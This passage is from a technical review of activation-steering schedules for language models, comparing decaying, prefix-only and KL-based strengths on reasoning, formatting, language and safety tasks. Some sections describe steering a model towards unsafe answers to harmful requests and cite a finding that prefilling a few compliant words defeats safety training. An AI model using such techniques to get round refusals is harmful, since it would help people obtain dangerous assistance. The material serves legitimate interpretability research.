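| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 48.5% | 69.7% | 80.6% |

Steering more than tripled the smaller model's score on GSM8K, but adding one word to the end of the prompt ("Since" for the 2B model, "to" for the 9B model) did about as well. Across both models and all four problem sets, the two methods' scores differed by less than one percentage point in seven of the eight cases. Steering with the difference of averages also tended to produce a particular first word, "If" in the smaller model and "First" in the larger one. So the steep decay seems to work mostly by determining how the answer begins, after which the model reasons on its own.

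The results are weaker evidence against constant steering. On Gemma 2 2B, a constant strength of 600 made the model repeat "Since Since Since". A constant of 200 kept some accuracy, which Xie still judged suboptimal. Both constants applied far more steering in total than the decaying schedule. If ω was 0.5 for this model too, decay from 600 averages less than 10 per token over 100 tokens, so even the lower constant steered at least 20 times as much. The comparison shows that steering strong enough to start the reasoning ruins the output if it continues at that strength, but it doesn't show that decay beats a well-chosen constant.

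Accuracy depended on k and was lower with k = 1 and k = 2, which leave more strength for later tokens. The best GSM8K score came from k = 3 and the best SVAMP score from k = 4. The table shows these two scores, so the 9B results for the autoencoder feature come from different schedules. Each experiment was run only once.

For formatting tasks, such as answering entirely in lower case, Xie used no decay, following the settings of an earlier paper. There, constant steering of the instruction-tuned 9B model with either of two autoencoder features raised the share of correct answers from 0% to more than 90%. Constant strength may suit this task because lower case has to hold at every word, while a steep decay may suit worked solutions because they mainly need the right beginning. However, Xie did not try decay on the formatting tasks.

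### Late starts, windows and phases

A schedule can also start late or switch on for only part of an answer. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) varied when steering happened, using features related to reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K. Earlier steering worked better with either one feature or ten. The paper suggests that the model may already have committed to an answer by the time late steering begins. Some unsteered answers were only about three tokens long, which left little room for a late start. A single feature could trigger reasoning if applied early, but ten led to longer answers, and the paper concludes that sustained reasoning depends on several features.

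*PAIR*, the method in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), learns a separate direction for each phase of a longer reasoning trace and switches between them as the reasoning advances. On GSM8K it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 79.3% to 84.6%, correcting 38.7% of the wrong answers and making 3.3% of the right ones wrong. Because the direction changes from phase to phase, this gain is weak evidence for how the strength should change. The runs that steered in only one phase are more relevant. Steering in either of the first two phases, which leaves more reasoning for the change to affect, was often more effective than steering later, even though the later states indicated more clearly whether the answer would be right.

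For models that write out their reasoning before a final answer, the end of the reasoning is a natural place to stop steering. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steers models towards emotions such as fear and sadness while they make choices about risk. Its main experiments steer every generated token. A supplementary experiment steers only the reasoning, at a fixed strength of 40, to find out where steering has its effect and to test a possible way to weaken that effect. The steered window is as long as the reasoning in each response, so there is no need to guess M.

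Schedules that start weak and grow stronger seem to be rare or nonexistent. One search of preprints found none, which is only weak evidence that nobody has tried them. The results on timing give little reason to expect them to work well for starting a behaviour. They might suit a behaviour that appears readily but fades over a long answer.

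## Stopping after the first few tokens

An instruction in a prompt appears once, before the answer begins, yet it can affect the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu ask whether steering can work in the same way. Their method, Prefix Steering, applies a constant strength to k tokens and then stops:

α_t = c for t < k, and α_t = 0 for t ≥ k

Counting starts at the last prompt token (t = 0). With k = 1, the method changes one hidden state in the prompt and none in the answer, so it is the same as first-step steering. With k = 5, it also steers the first four generated tokens. The steering direction is the usual difference of averages.

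After steering stops at token k, it can affect later tokens only through the altered cache and the tokens already generated. In one example, a user asks OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, how to make a synthetic opioid. When steering acts only on the last prompt token, the model writes "Sorry" and goes on to refuse. The refusal could continue because of the altered cache or because of the word "Sorry", since an unsteered model would probably also refuse after that word.

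Zhu and Zhu say that their behavioural experiments do not separate these two routes. Two tests could separate them. The first would let the steered model write its first few words, then rebuild the cache from the same text without steering. If the refusal continues, the words were enough to sustain it. The second would keep the steered cache but force the model to begin with the words it would have written unsteered. If the model still refuses, the cache was enough.

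### Standing in for a prompt token

The paper's theory covers only the cache route, and only one attention head in one layer. It concerns whether steering an existing token can give that head the same output as adding a token to the prompt.

The head's output is a weighted average of values. Suppose the last prompt token has weight a_n and value v_n, and an added token would have weight a_p and value v_p. These weights are the ones before the head divides by their total. Steering the last token changes its key, which sets its weight, and also its value. The output matches if the steered token does the work of both tokens:

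new weight = a_n + a_p

new value = (a_n v_n + a_p v_p) / (a_n + a_p)

For example, suppose the last token has weight 3 and value 2, the added token has weight 1 and value 6, and the rest of the context has weight 6 and average value 1. With the added token, the output is (6 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/10 = 1.8. To produce the same output without the added token, steering has to raise the last token's weight from 3 to 4 and its value from 2 to 3, which gives (6 × 1 + 4 × 3)/10 = 1.8.

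This requires control over the weight and the value separately. Zhu and Zhu therefore assume that some direction z in the hidden-state space changes the token's attention score but not its value. The vector to add is then

r = [a_p / (a_n + a_p)] (h_p − h_n) + s z

where h_n and h_p are the hidden states of the two tokens. The first term gives the right value, and the number s adjusts the attention score until the weight is right too. In the example, the state moves a quarter of the way towards the added token's state, and its score has to rise by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

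That vector fits one query, but every later token has its own query. The match still holds if the query changes only at right angles to both the difference between the two tokens' original keys and the change that steering makes to the key. If queries have 128 entries, the query can therefore change freely in at least 126 dimensions. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match holds.

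The match is harder to keep with more tokens. The relative weights of all the steered and added tokens must stay fixed, and each extra token can add another key direction along which the query must not change. Four added tokens and four steered ones can constrain the query in eight dimensions instead of two. Steering more positions with the same vector therefore does not necessarily make the imitation more robust.

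The proof assumes that the states in the context, before the intervention, and the query are the same in both runs. In a real model, steering at one layer changes the states at later layers, and soon the generated words as well. The proof also leaves out normalisation and the encoding of token positions. A real layer has many heads, all of which receive the same r, and Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each can be matched separately but no single vector matches both. (The matrix that combines the heads can sometimes cancel the remaining differences.)

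The paper's measurements on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, which use the model's actual attention computation, follow the predicted pattern. The error was very small on the matching set and grew with distance from it, and adding prompt tokens or steered tokens generally made it larger. The vector r also depends on the prompt, whereas practical steering reuses one direction for every prompt. The cosine similarity between r and the reused direction was positive at every layer tested, which the appendix describes as partial alignment. The theory thus makes it plausible that brief steering can work, but whether steering one token is enough to change behaviour has to be tested experimentally.

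### One strong push or many weak ones

A related result shows how strength can replace duration. Suppose constant steering adds λr at a set of positions, and one wants the same effect on a head's output from a single position j in that set. The strength needed there is

β* = λ × (attention weight on all steered positions) / (attention weight on position j)

If the steered positions together receive 0.6 of the attention and position j receives 0.2, then β* = 3λ. Constant steering adds 0.6 × λ times the vector's value to the output, and a single push of 3λ at position j adds the same amount, since 0.2 × 3λ = 0.6 × λ. If all k steered positions receive equal attention, β* = kλ.

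The match is exact only if steering does not change the attention weights. Otherwise, the upper bound on the error contains the squares of both strengths, so the bound loosens as β* grows. β* also changes during an answer, because constant steering adds each new token to the steered set. If the set's share of attention rose to 0.7 while position j's share fell to 0.05, β* would be 14λ.

Zhu and Zhu tested the formula on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help, by comparing single-token steering with 128 steered positions at λ = 0.1. Of the strengths they tried, β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output. They did not use it to choose strengths for their behavioural tests, because perfectly reproducing the effect of constant steering might also reproduce its damage. The formula also does not give the strength at which text breaks down. In the experiments by Gao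 and colleagues, steering at the last prompt token and steering at every output token reached the same limit.

### Duration and strength in practice

The behavioural experiments used OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B and Alibaba's Qwen3 at 1.7B and 14B. Three of the five tasks were positive sentiment, politeness and safe answers to HarmBench requests, and ability was measured on MMLU-Pro. The other two concerned the format of the last line in solutions to MATH-500 problems, and ability was measured by whether the solution was correct.

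Zhu and Zhu chose from strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, where a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the average hidden state at that layer. If a state of average length is at right angles to the direction, a strength of 0.1 turns it by about 6 degrees, a strength of 1 by 45 degrees and a strength of 10 by about 84 degrees. They also tried COAST, a method that sets the angle between the state and the direction without changing the state's length, while disturbing other features as little as possible. For each model and task, they chose the layer and strength on 50 examples held out from the final tests, under their rule that steering must keep at least 80% of the unsteered ability score.

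The results appear in plots rather than tables, so only the pattern is clear. On OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix kept most of the safety gain from constant steering and more of the MMLU-Pro score. Longer prefixes added a little safety but reduced ability more. Stronger steering partly made up for a shorter prefix, but under constant steering it greatly reduced ability for little extra safety. Across the four models and five tasks, steering only the first token or the first five often kept much of the target behaviour and more of the ability, although constant steering produced more of the behaviour in some cases.

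This comparison is fairer than one at equal strength, because the curve for constant steering includes weak settings. But the strengths tested are ten times apart, and a constant of 0.03 or 0.3 might have done better than any that Zhu and Zhu tried. The selection is also noisy, because a few lucky answers can decide which strength passes. If a model solves 30 of the 50 tuning problems unsteered, a setting passes the 80% rule by solving at least 24. The directions also come from hidden states at the last prompt token, which is where one-token steering applies them. Constant steering applies the same vector to generated tokens, where it may fit less well.

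The formatting tasks are the most surprising, because the behaviour has to appear long after the steering stops. One task required the solution to end with "The answer is" followed by the answer in a box, and the other required the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu found the steering direction by comparing 50 problems with the formatting instruction to the same 50 without it. They then steered the start of the model's solutions to 400 other problems and let it write up to 4,096 tokens for each. The judge accepted an answer only if it ended with a separate line in the right form. Steering a short prefix still influenced that line, even though the model's reasoning came first.

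An instruction in the prompt worked well for boxed answers, while steering worked better for plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so producing a plain answer requires overriding that tendency. The first words of a solution usually indicate little about the format of its last line, so the cache seems the more plausible explanation, though early words could also set a style that leads to one format or the other.

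### Vectors trained for the prompt alone

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train vectors specifically for use on a few prompt tokens, whereas a difference of averages is not designed for brief steering. Each vector targets a concept that should appear in the answer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The training data are 72 ordinary instructions, each paired with a response that includes the concept. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts the vector and its strength together to make those responses more likely, so nobody has to search for a strength afterwards.

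The experiment varied which tokens the vector steered, using ten concepts per model. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is low if any one of them is low. The table gives the overall score first and the concept score second, each at the training settings that maximize that score.

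| Steered tokens | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and answer | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First two | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Last two of the prompt | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.94 | 1.11 / 1.28 |
| First two and last two of the prompt | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |

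Steering four tokens gave the best overall score in all three models, and steering eight did slightly worse. Steering the whole prompt made the concept appear most in the output, but its overall score was the lowest or joint lowest. In Gemma 2, the four tokens belong to the chat template that surrounds the user's message. The tokens of the question itself are not steered, which may be why so little quality is lost.

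The row for the first two tokens also shows that the cache route can at least start a behaviour. Those tokens come before the question, and their own states do not produce any word of the answer, so they can affect it only through attention to their altered keys and values. The generated words may then help to sustain the behaviour.

On 500 concepts in the Gemma models and 100 in Qwen, the four-token vectors again scored higher than full-sequence vectors trained with the same objective. The gap was small in Gemma 2 2B (0.758 versus 0.736) and larger in Qwen (1.049 versus 0.919). A vector computed as a difference of averages and applied to the whole sequence scored 0.297 in Gemma 2 2B.

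The test of ability used GSM8K problems in prompts of about 1,000 tokens, most of them worked examples. Bao and colleagues averaged the results over 50 concepts:

| Measure and steering | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unsteered | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy, whole sequence | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Accuracy, whole sequence at half strength | 33.6% | 75.2% | 82.0% |
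| Accuracy, four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Concept score, whole sequence | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Concept score, four prompt tokens | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

In Qwen, steering only the first four tokens expressed the concept as well as steering the whole sequence, and accuracy was much higher (78.2% compared with 6.6%). The Gemma results are less impressive because the four-token vector preserved accuracy partly by steering much less. Some of the lost accuracy was due to the format of the answers rather than arithmetic errors. With a programming vector, for example, Qwen answered one problem with code that would compute the right answer, but this was marked wrong.

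In the two larger models, steering the whole sequence at half strength gave better accuracy than the four-token method. Bao and colleagues do not report how much of the concept remained on these problems at half strength. When the prompt told the model to avoid the concept, half-strength steering nearly failed, scoring 0.15 overall in Qwen, compared with 0.71 for the four-token vector and 0.91 for full-strength steering of the whole sequence. Full-strength steering was the hardest to override, but it was also the most damaging.

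The trained vectors for the two uses point in different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.25. Bao and colleagues conclude that a whole-sequence vector, including a difference of averages, cannot simply be applied to a few prompt tokens instead. Zhu and Zhu did roughly that and still got results. The tasks may explain the difference. Making an answer polite is probably easier than making it mention a particular subject, and Bao and colleagues also describe broad behaviours as easier to steer.

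### How much the opening decides

After steering stops, the text already generated can still influence the rest of the response. For refusal, this influence is strong. According to the review of earlier work in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), starting a response with a few compliant words is enough to get past a model's safety training. This method doesn't edit hidden states directly, so the effect comes from the words alone.

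Other properties depend less tightly on the opening. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that first tokens such as "First" and "Okay" lead to reasoning of different lengths, although neither word states a length, and that their influence lasts beyond the early text. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct continue from each of its 20 most probable first tokens on GSM8K problems. The continuations differed in meaning even without the first token, but the share of correct answers was nearly the same for all 20. In one case, solutions beginning with "Convert" and "Initially", ranked 19th and 20th, reached the same correct answer as those from the top two tokens.

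So the first token can affect how a model answers without changing whether the answer is correct. This suits Prefix Steering, which aims to change the manner of an answer without affecting the model's ability. The evidence comes from only a few tasks, though. *On the Tip of the Tongue* also found that a generic opening did not help models recall a fact, because it contained no information about the answer.

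The cache route has a different weakness, which is that a longer context can dilute the effect of the steered tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly, one steered token would receive 1% of it in a context of 100 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 1,000. Real attention is far from even, and a model may keep attending to the end of the prompt. Still, dilution would explain why four steered tokens had so little effect on Gemma 2 2B with long prompts. It would not explain why Qwen 2.5 32B did well on prompts of the same length, unless the larger model is better at attending to the steered tokens or needs less steering.

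### Why one token was not enough for Italian

First-step steering almost never changed the language of an answer in the 2024 experiments by Scalena and colleagues, even when, as with "Due", the first word came out right. Prefix Steering with k = 1 uses the same schedule, but the two sets of experiments differ in almost everything else:

| | Scalena and colleagues | Zhu and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Language, safety, formality | Safety, sentiment, politeness, format of the last line |
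| Model | Mistral 7B Instruct | Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, OLMo 3 7B and 32B |
| Where the vector goes | Output of every attention head in every layer | Residual stream at one chosen layer |
| Strength | −1 to 4 times the difference of averages | 0.01 to 10 times the average length of a state |
| Choice of strength | Same range for every behaviour | Best of four on 50 examples, for each model and task |

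Of the differences that might explain these results, the task has the best evidence behind it. The 2024 experiments used the same model, site and range of strengths for every behaviour, but first-step steering did well only for safe and formal answers. Mistral gives such answers by default, so steering a single step had little to change. Safe, positive and polite answers are also close to what developers train chat models to give.

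Defaults cannot fully explain the results, because Prefix Steering also worked for plain-text answers, which seem to go against the models' habits. But that format has to appear only once, at the end. To stay in Italian, a model has to keep choosing Italian words while an English question is still in the context, and it could return to English at any word. A refusal is easier to sustain because "Sorry" makes the next words of a refusal more likely, whereas "Due" is a word in both Italian and English. An opening that exists only in Italian might have kept the response in Italian.

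Strength probably also matters, but the two scales are not comparable. A strength of 1 in the 2024 experiments adds the average effect of the worked examples on each attention head, while a strength of 1 in Zhu and Zhu adds a vector as long as a whole hidden state. Some of the 2024 failures came from steering too weakly, since stronger initial steering was enough for French and Spanish on the desert question, though not for Italian.

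The effect of where the vector is added is conjecture. A vector added to the residual stream partway up the model changes the keys and values in every layer above it. Additions to attention heads near the top affect the next word but can change the cache in only a few layers, and additions in the last layer can't change it at all. Scalena and colleagues found that their vectors were longer from the middle layers onwards, so more of the steering may have gone into choosing the first word, and less into anything that later words could attend to.

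The newer models may also respond better to a brief signal than Mistral 7B did. The strong result for Qwen 2.5 32B on long prompts fits that idea, but it comes from another model family and from trained vectors. The most direct test would be to steer OLMo 3 or Qwen3 towards Italian with prefixes of one and five tokens, which neither group tried. If one token failed and five succeeded, an ambiguous first word would be a likely cause. If both failed at every usable strength, steering towards Italian would need to last longer.

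## Strength set by how far steering would move the prediction

Prefix Steering stops after a preset number of tokens, whether or not the answer is in Italian by then. Dynamic Activation Composition (DAC) instead sets the strength during generation. Before each token, it tests how much strong steering would change the model's prediction, and it steers strongly if the change is large. If the prediction would barely change, DAC adds almost no steering, because the answer has presumably taken on the behaviour already. Scalena and colleagues designed DAC to prevent over-steering and to save users from having to search for a good strength for each behaviour.

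### The calculation at one step

At each decoding step, the software does the following, at the cost of extra runs of the model:

1. Predict the next token without steering. Call this prediction P.
2. Predict it again with a trial strength of 2. Call this prediction Q.
3. From each prediction, keep the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a cutoff, called p_top.
4. Merge the two sets of tokens, and rescale P and Q so that each adds up to 1 over the merged set.
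5. Set α_t = min(KL(P ‖ Q), 2).

The model then makes its actual prediction with strength α_t.

In a made-up example, the next token can be an English word, a numeral that fits either language, or an Italian word, in that order. The steering direction points towards Italian, and for now the cutoff is high enough to keep all three tokens.

| Context | Unsteered | Trial strength of 2 | KL | α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
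| Start of the answer | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Answer already in Italian | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Start, with English almost certain | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 4.45 | 2 |

For the first row, the sum is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7), or about 1.17. The numeral's term is zero because steering leaves its probability unchanged. In the last row, the KL divergence is more than twice the cap, so the strength is 2.

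A strength of 1.17 moves the prediction less than the trial did. If each logit changes in proportion to the strength, as in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the Italian word in the first row has a probability of about 42% instead of 70%. It is still the most probable token, so greedy decoding picks it.

### What the cutoff changes

In the first row, a cutoff of 0.4 keeps only the English word from the unsteered prediction and only the Italian word from the steered one. Rescaling over these two words gives unsteered probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125, which steering swaps. The KL divergence rises from 1.17 to 1.46 because it no longer includes the numeral, which had the same probability in both predictions. In the second row, the cutoff keeps only the Italian word from both predictions, so its probability becomes 1 in each and the KL divergence is exactly zero.

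A low cutoff therefore makes DAC behave partly like a gate. With a cutoff of 0.4, the strength is zero whenever the same token is the most likely in both predictions and has a probability of at least 0.4 in each, however much steering changes its lead over other tokens.

Scalena and colleagues found that lower cutoffs gave a sharper spike in strength at the start of an answer. They argue that with a high cutoff, the comparison includes many tokens that are improbable with or without steering, and so underestimates how much steering the answer needs. In two of their individual examples, a cutoff of 0.95 left an answer meant to be in French in English, and one meant to be informal still formal. The same prompts gave French and informal answers at 0.6. The main experiments used 0.4, although they name 0.5 as the best value across all tasks.

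### Steering towards two properties

DAC gives each property its own coefficient. To make an answer both Italian and informal, the software compares the unsteered prediction with one steered only towards Italian and another steered only towards informal language. It then adds both vectors, each multiplied by its own result:

total push at step t = α_t(Italian) × Δ_t(Italian) + α_t(informal) × Δ_t(informal)

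Δ_t is the property's vector at step t. The coefficient for Italian can fall after a few Italian words while the coefficient for informal language stays high until the first slang word.

This calculation tests each vector separately, so it does not measure their combined effect. If both vectors favour the same token and each trial gives the shift in the first row of the table, each property gets a coefficient of 1.17. Together, the vectors then shift the prediction more than either trial did. The cap doesn't prevent this because it applies to each property separately.

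Scalena and colleagues tested pairs of properties on Mistral 7B Instruct. They combined unsafe answers with each of four languages, and formal or informal style with Italian or French. For each pair, they compared DAC with first-step steering, constant steering, linear decay and worked examples in the prompt. The fixed schedules used the strengths that had worked best, which were 1 for language and informal style and 1.5 for unsafe answers.

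The worked examples got the model to use the right language, but it mostly ignored the other property in them. Steering generally produced both properties with little loss of fluency, and in most cases DAC gave the best tradeoff between producing the properties and staying fluent. The paper shows these results as plots without numbers, so the size of DAC's advantage is hard to judge.

Two features of the evaluation weaken the fluency result. Scalena and colleagues measured the perplexity gap only on prompts where the worked examples had produced an answer with both properties. Since the model usually ignored one of the properties, the fluency scores probably come from a minority of the prompts. DAC also steered much less than the fixed schedules after the first few tokens, so some of its advantage may come from less total steering, as with linear decay.

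### How the strength changes during an answer

When Scalena and colleagues steered a model towards a language and unsafe answers at once, the average coefficient fell sharply after the first few tokens. The language steering weakened once the model had written a few complete words in that language, and the coefficient for unsafe answers dropped once the model had begun to comply with the request. Linear decay would still be close to full strength at that point in a long answer, and they conclude that it probably steers too strongly in the middle.

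The vectors shrink as an answer goes on, so a trial strength of 2 changes the activations less at token 20 than at token 1. This may explain a small part of the fall.

As steering strength fell, some later tokens closely related to the property still received more steering than the ordinary words around them. A schedule based on position can't make this adjustment. For example, a model steered towards Italian was asked in English to list five fruits. It began with a list number and "Mango", a word in both languages, then wrote the English plural "Mangoes" before continuing in Italian with "sono frutti tropicali". First-step steering would have applied only to the list number.

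The paper's appendix also gives perplexity gaps for DAC on the seven single-property examples from the comparison of constant steering with decay in the section on fixed schedules. The last column gives the smallest gap for any constant strength that still produced the target behaviour, with that strength in brackets.

| Target | DAC, cutoff 0.5 | Constant 1 | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.54 (2) |
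| French | 2.48 | 2.32 | 1.65 (2) |
| Spanish | 3.26 | 3.45 | 2.32 (2) |
| Chinese | 18.05 | 18.05 | 6.17 (2) |
| Safe | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 (1) |
| Unsafe | 1.31 | 1.85 | 1.85 (1) |
| Formal | 21.90 | 36.77 | 20.15 (0.5) |

DAC did better than a constant of 1 in three rows, worse in two and equally well in two. The best constant beat DAC in six of the seven rows, but that constant ranged from 0.5 to 2, so no one could have picked it without seeing the results. On these few examples, DAC looks more like a reasonable default that needs no tuning for each behaviour than a way to beat a well-tuned constant.

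The formal example also shows a limit of the scores. The model's task was to rewrite an informal sentence, but with DAC it wrote, "It is not within the purview of this text to make inquiries". The classifier correctly rated this as formal, even though the model had not rewritten the sentence.

### Why the size of the shift can mislead

The KL divergence is a number of nats, while the coefficient is a multiple of a vector. DAC sets one equal to the other, and nothing in the theory fixes that exchange rate. If Scalena and colleagues had used base-2 logarithms, every coefficient below the cap would have been 44% larger, and the first row of the worked example would have had a strength of 1.68. A general version of the rule would be

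α_t = min(c × KL(P ‖ Q), α_max)

with the trial strength, the multiplier c and the cap α_max all left to choose. DAC sets them to 2, 1 and 2. These values suit its vectors, for which the best constants in the two-property tests lay between 1 and 1.5. They would not suit the unit-length directions of Klerings and colleagues, which needed such large strengths that a cap of 2 would make steering nearly useless. Anyone using DAC with such directions has to rescale them first, which brings back some of the tuning that DAC was meant to remove. Scalena and colleagues tested only one model and one way of making vectors, and they leave other kinds of vector to future work.

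A small shift is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the behaviour is already present or that the trial push was too weak to produce it. In the two-token example from the section on strength, the trial push raises "Due" only from 1% to 36%. The KL divergence is about 0.39, so DAC would steer with a strength of 0.39 and leave "Due" at about 2%. With a cutoff of 0.4, only "Two" survives from either prediction, so the strength is zero. Neither strength is enough for the model to write the Italian word, yet DAC steers as weakly as it would if the answer were already Italian. In Scalena and colleagues' experiments, a strength of 2 was usually enough to change the language, so this problem may have been rare there. It would matter more for a behaviour that is harder to induce.

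A large shift can also be misleading, because the calculation uses only probabilities and does not distinguish a useful change from damage. In the first row of the worked example, the strength would be 1.17 whether the third token was the right Italian word or gibberish. If a vector breaks the prediction at a strength of 2, the KL divergence is large, and DAC applies a strength close to 2. The cap limits the damage only if steering at the cap does not break the prediction.

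### Steering less when the shift is large

The same measurement can serve as a limit. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, try a set A of candidate strengths and take the largest one that keeps the KL divergence below a limit ε:

α* = max { α in A : KL(P ‖ P_α) ≤ ε }

P_α is the prediction with steering strength α. The paper describes this rule as a simplified version of DAC, but it steers less when a trial push would change the prediction a lot, whereas DAC steers more.

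The worked example shows the difference. Suppose the limit is 0.1 nats, the candidate strengths are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the logits change in proportion to the strength.

| Context | KL at strength 2 | DAC | Largest strength within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.5 |
| Answer already in Italian | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Start, with English almost certain | 4.45 | 2 | 0.5 |

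With the KL limit, the model writes the English word in both opening contexts under greedy decoding, because a limit of 0.5 is too low to change its first choice. A higher limit would help, but it would also allow larger shifts everywhere. If there are only two possible tokens and the model gives one of them 99%, making the other equally likely requires a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, so any lower limit prevents it.

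Once the answer is in Italian, steering hardly changes the prediction of the next word, so the KL limit allows the full strength of 2. Steering at that strength still alters the cache, which is the over-steering DAC was designed to avoid. Because the limit applies only to the next prediction, it does not control damage that appears only several tokens later.

DAC's rule makes sense when the user trusts the vector and the model needs strong steering to start a behaviour but will then continue it unaided, such as answering in another language. A KL limit makes more sense when the vector is noisy, or when one bad token can do a lot of damage and the behaviour can build up through many small changes. Zhao and colleagues have reason to be cautious because they steer agents through many-turn tasks in simulated households, shops, laboratories and grid worlds, where a badly formed command fails.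 Their vectors also come from a small number of past attempts. For each new task, the software retrieves eight similar tasks and compares successful attempts with failed ones, or useful steps with repeated and invalid ones. It then uses the main direction of difference as the steering vector.

The agents did better with this steering than without it. The average in the table combines a success rate from one environment with rewards from the other three.

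| Method | MiniCPM3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or memory | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, one vector for all tasks | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Neural Procedural Memory | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written workflows in the prompt | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Neural Procedural Memory and workflows | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

These scores don't isolate the effect of the KL limit, because Neural Procedural Memory differs from the single-vector baseline in both the direction and the strength of steering. Choosing a vector to fit the task may account for the whole improvement.

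The strength probably doesn't change from token to token either, although the formula would allow it because P depends on the text so far. The paper lists the time for a single search for the strength, separate from decoding, and reports no measurable delay per token. Its discussion of limitations also describes the steering as constant during generation and leaves methods that adapt during generation to future work.

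### One limit for the whole answer

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) shorten the reasoning that models write before an answer, using a KL limit to choose a single constant steering strength. The steering vector is the average difference between 50 concise solutions written by GPT-4o and the target model's own long solutions to the same problems.

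They derive the strength instead of searching for it. For any two sets of logits, the KL divergence between the resulting predictions is at most a quarter of the squared distance between the logits. Let a be the distance that the logits move per unit of strength when the push is small, and let L limit how fast that sensitivity changes as the push grows. Then

KL(P ‖ P_α) ≤ ¼ (aα + ½Lα²)²

Setting the right-hand side equal to a limit ε and solving for α gives a safe strength. If L is negligible, α = 2√ε / a, so a layer where the vector moves the logits twice as far gets half the strength. With the limit of 0.001 nats used by Azizi and colleagues, α is about 0.063/a. They solve a slightly simpler equation and then shrink the result to compensate.

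The inequality is a theorem, but the strength used in practice depends on estimates from 50 hidden states. Azizi and colleagues take the median sensitivity as a, so about half of those states are more sensitive than the formula assumes. At a state twice as sensitive as the median, the bound allows a KL divergence of 0.004 instead of 0.001. They calculate the strength once and apply the same steering at every decoding step. Recomputing a at every token would give a token-by-token schedule.

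| Model and problems | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Tokens, unsteered | Tokens, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 3,984 | 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.6% | 88.6% | 1,080 | 536 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 89.2% | 89.2% | 3,554 | 2,353 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.3% | 2,610 | 850 |
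| QwQ 32B, MATH-500 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 4,508 | 2,222 |
| QwQ 32B, GSM8K | 96.5% | 96.4% | 1,530 | 830 |

The reasoning became 34% to 67% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. Azizi and colleagues also tried strengths from 0 to 0.5 with the 7B model on MATH-500. As the strength increased, the reasoning at first got much shorter with little effect on accuracy, but past a certain point accuracy fell quickly. The calculated strength was close to that point. This is good evidence that a KL limit can find a useful constant, though the test covers only one model and one set of problems.

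The result is surprising because a KL divergence of 0.001 can shift a 50/50 choice between two tokens only to about 52/48. Such changes may add up, since a limit of 0.001 at each of 3,984 tokens allows about 4 nats over the whole solution. They could matter most where the model is about equally likely to check its work again or stop. The actual shifts may also have exceeded the limit, because a is estimated as a median and the bound ignores the effects of earlier steering that remain in the cache.

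### The best strength for each token

The KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions measures how much steering changes the prediction, but not whether the change improves it. In *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) derive a strength that takes improvement into account. Their method is related to activation steering, but it adds a vector δ to the logits instead of changing the hidden states. They briefly fine-tune a model and compute δ at each step from the difference between its prediction and the original model's.

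If p is the current prediction and e is a vector with 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others, the best strength at that token is approximately

μ* = (e − p) · δ / ‖δ‖²

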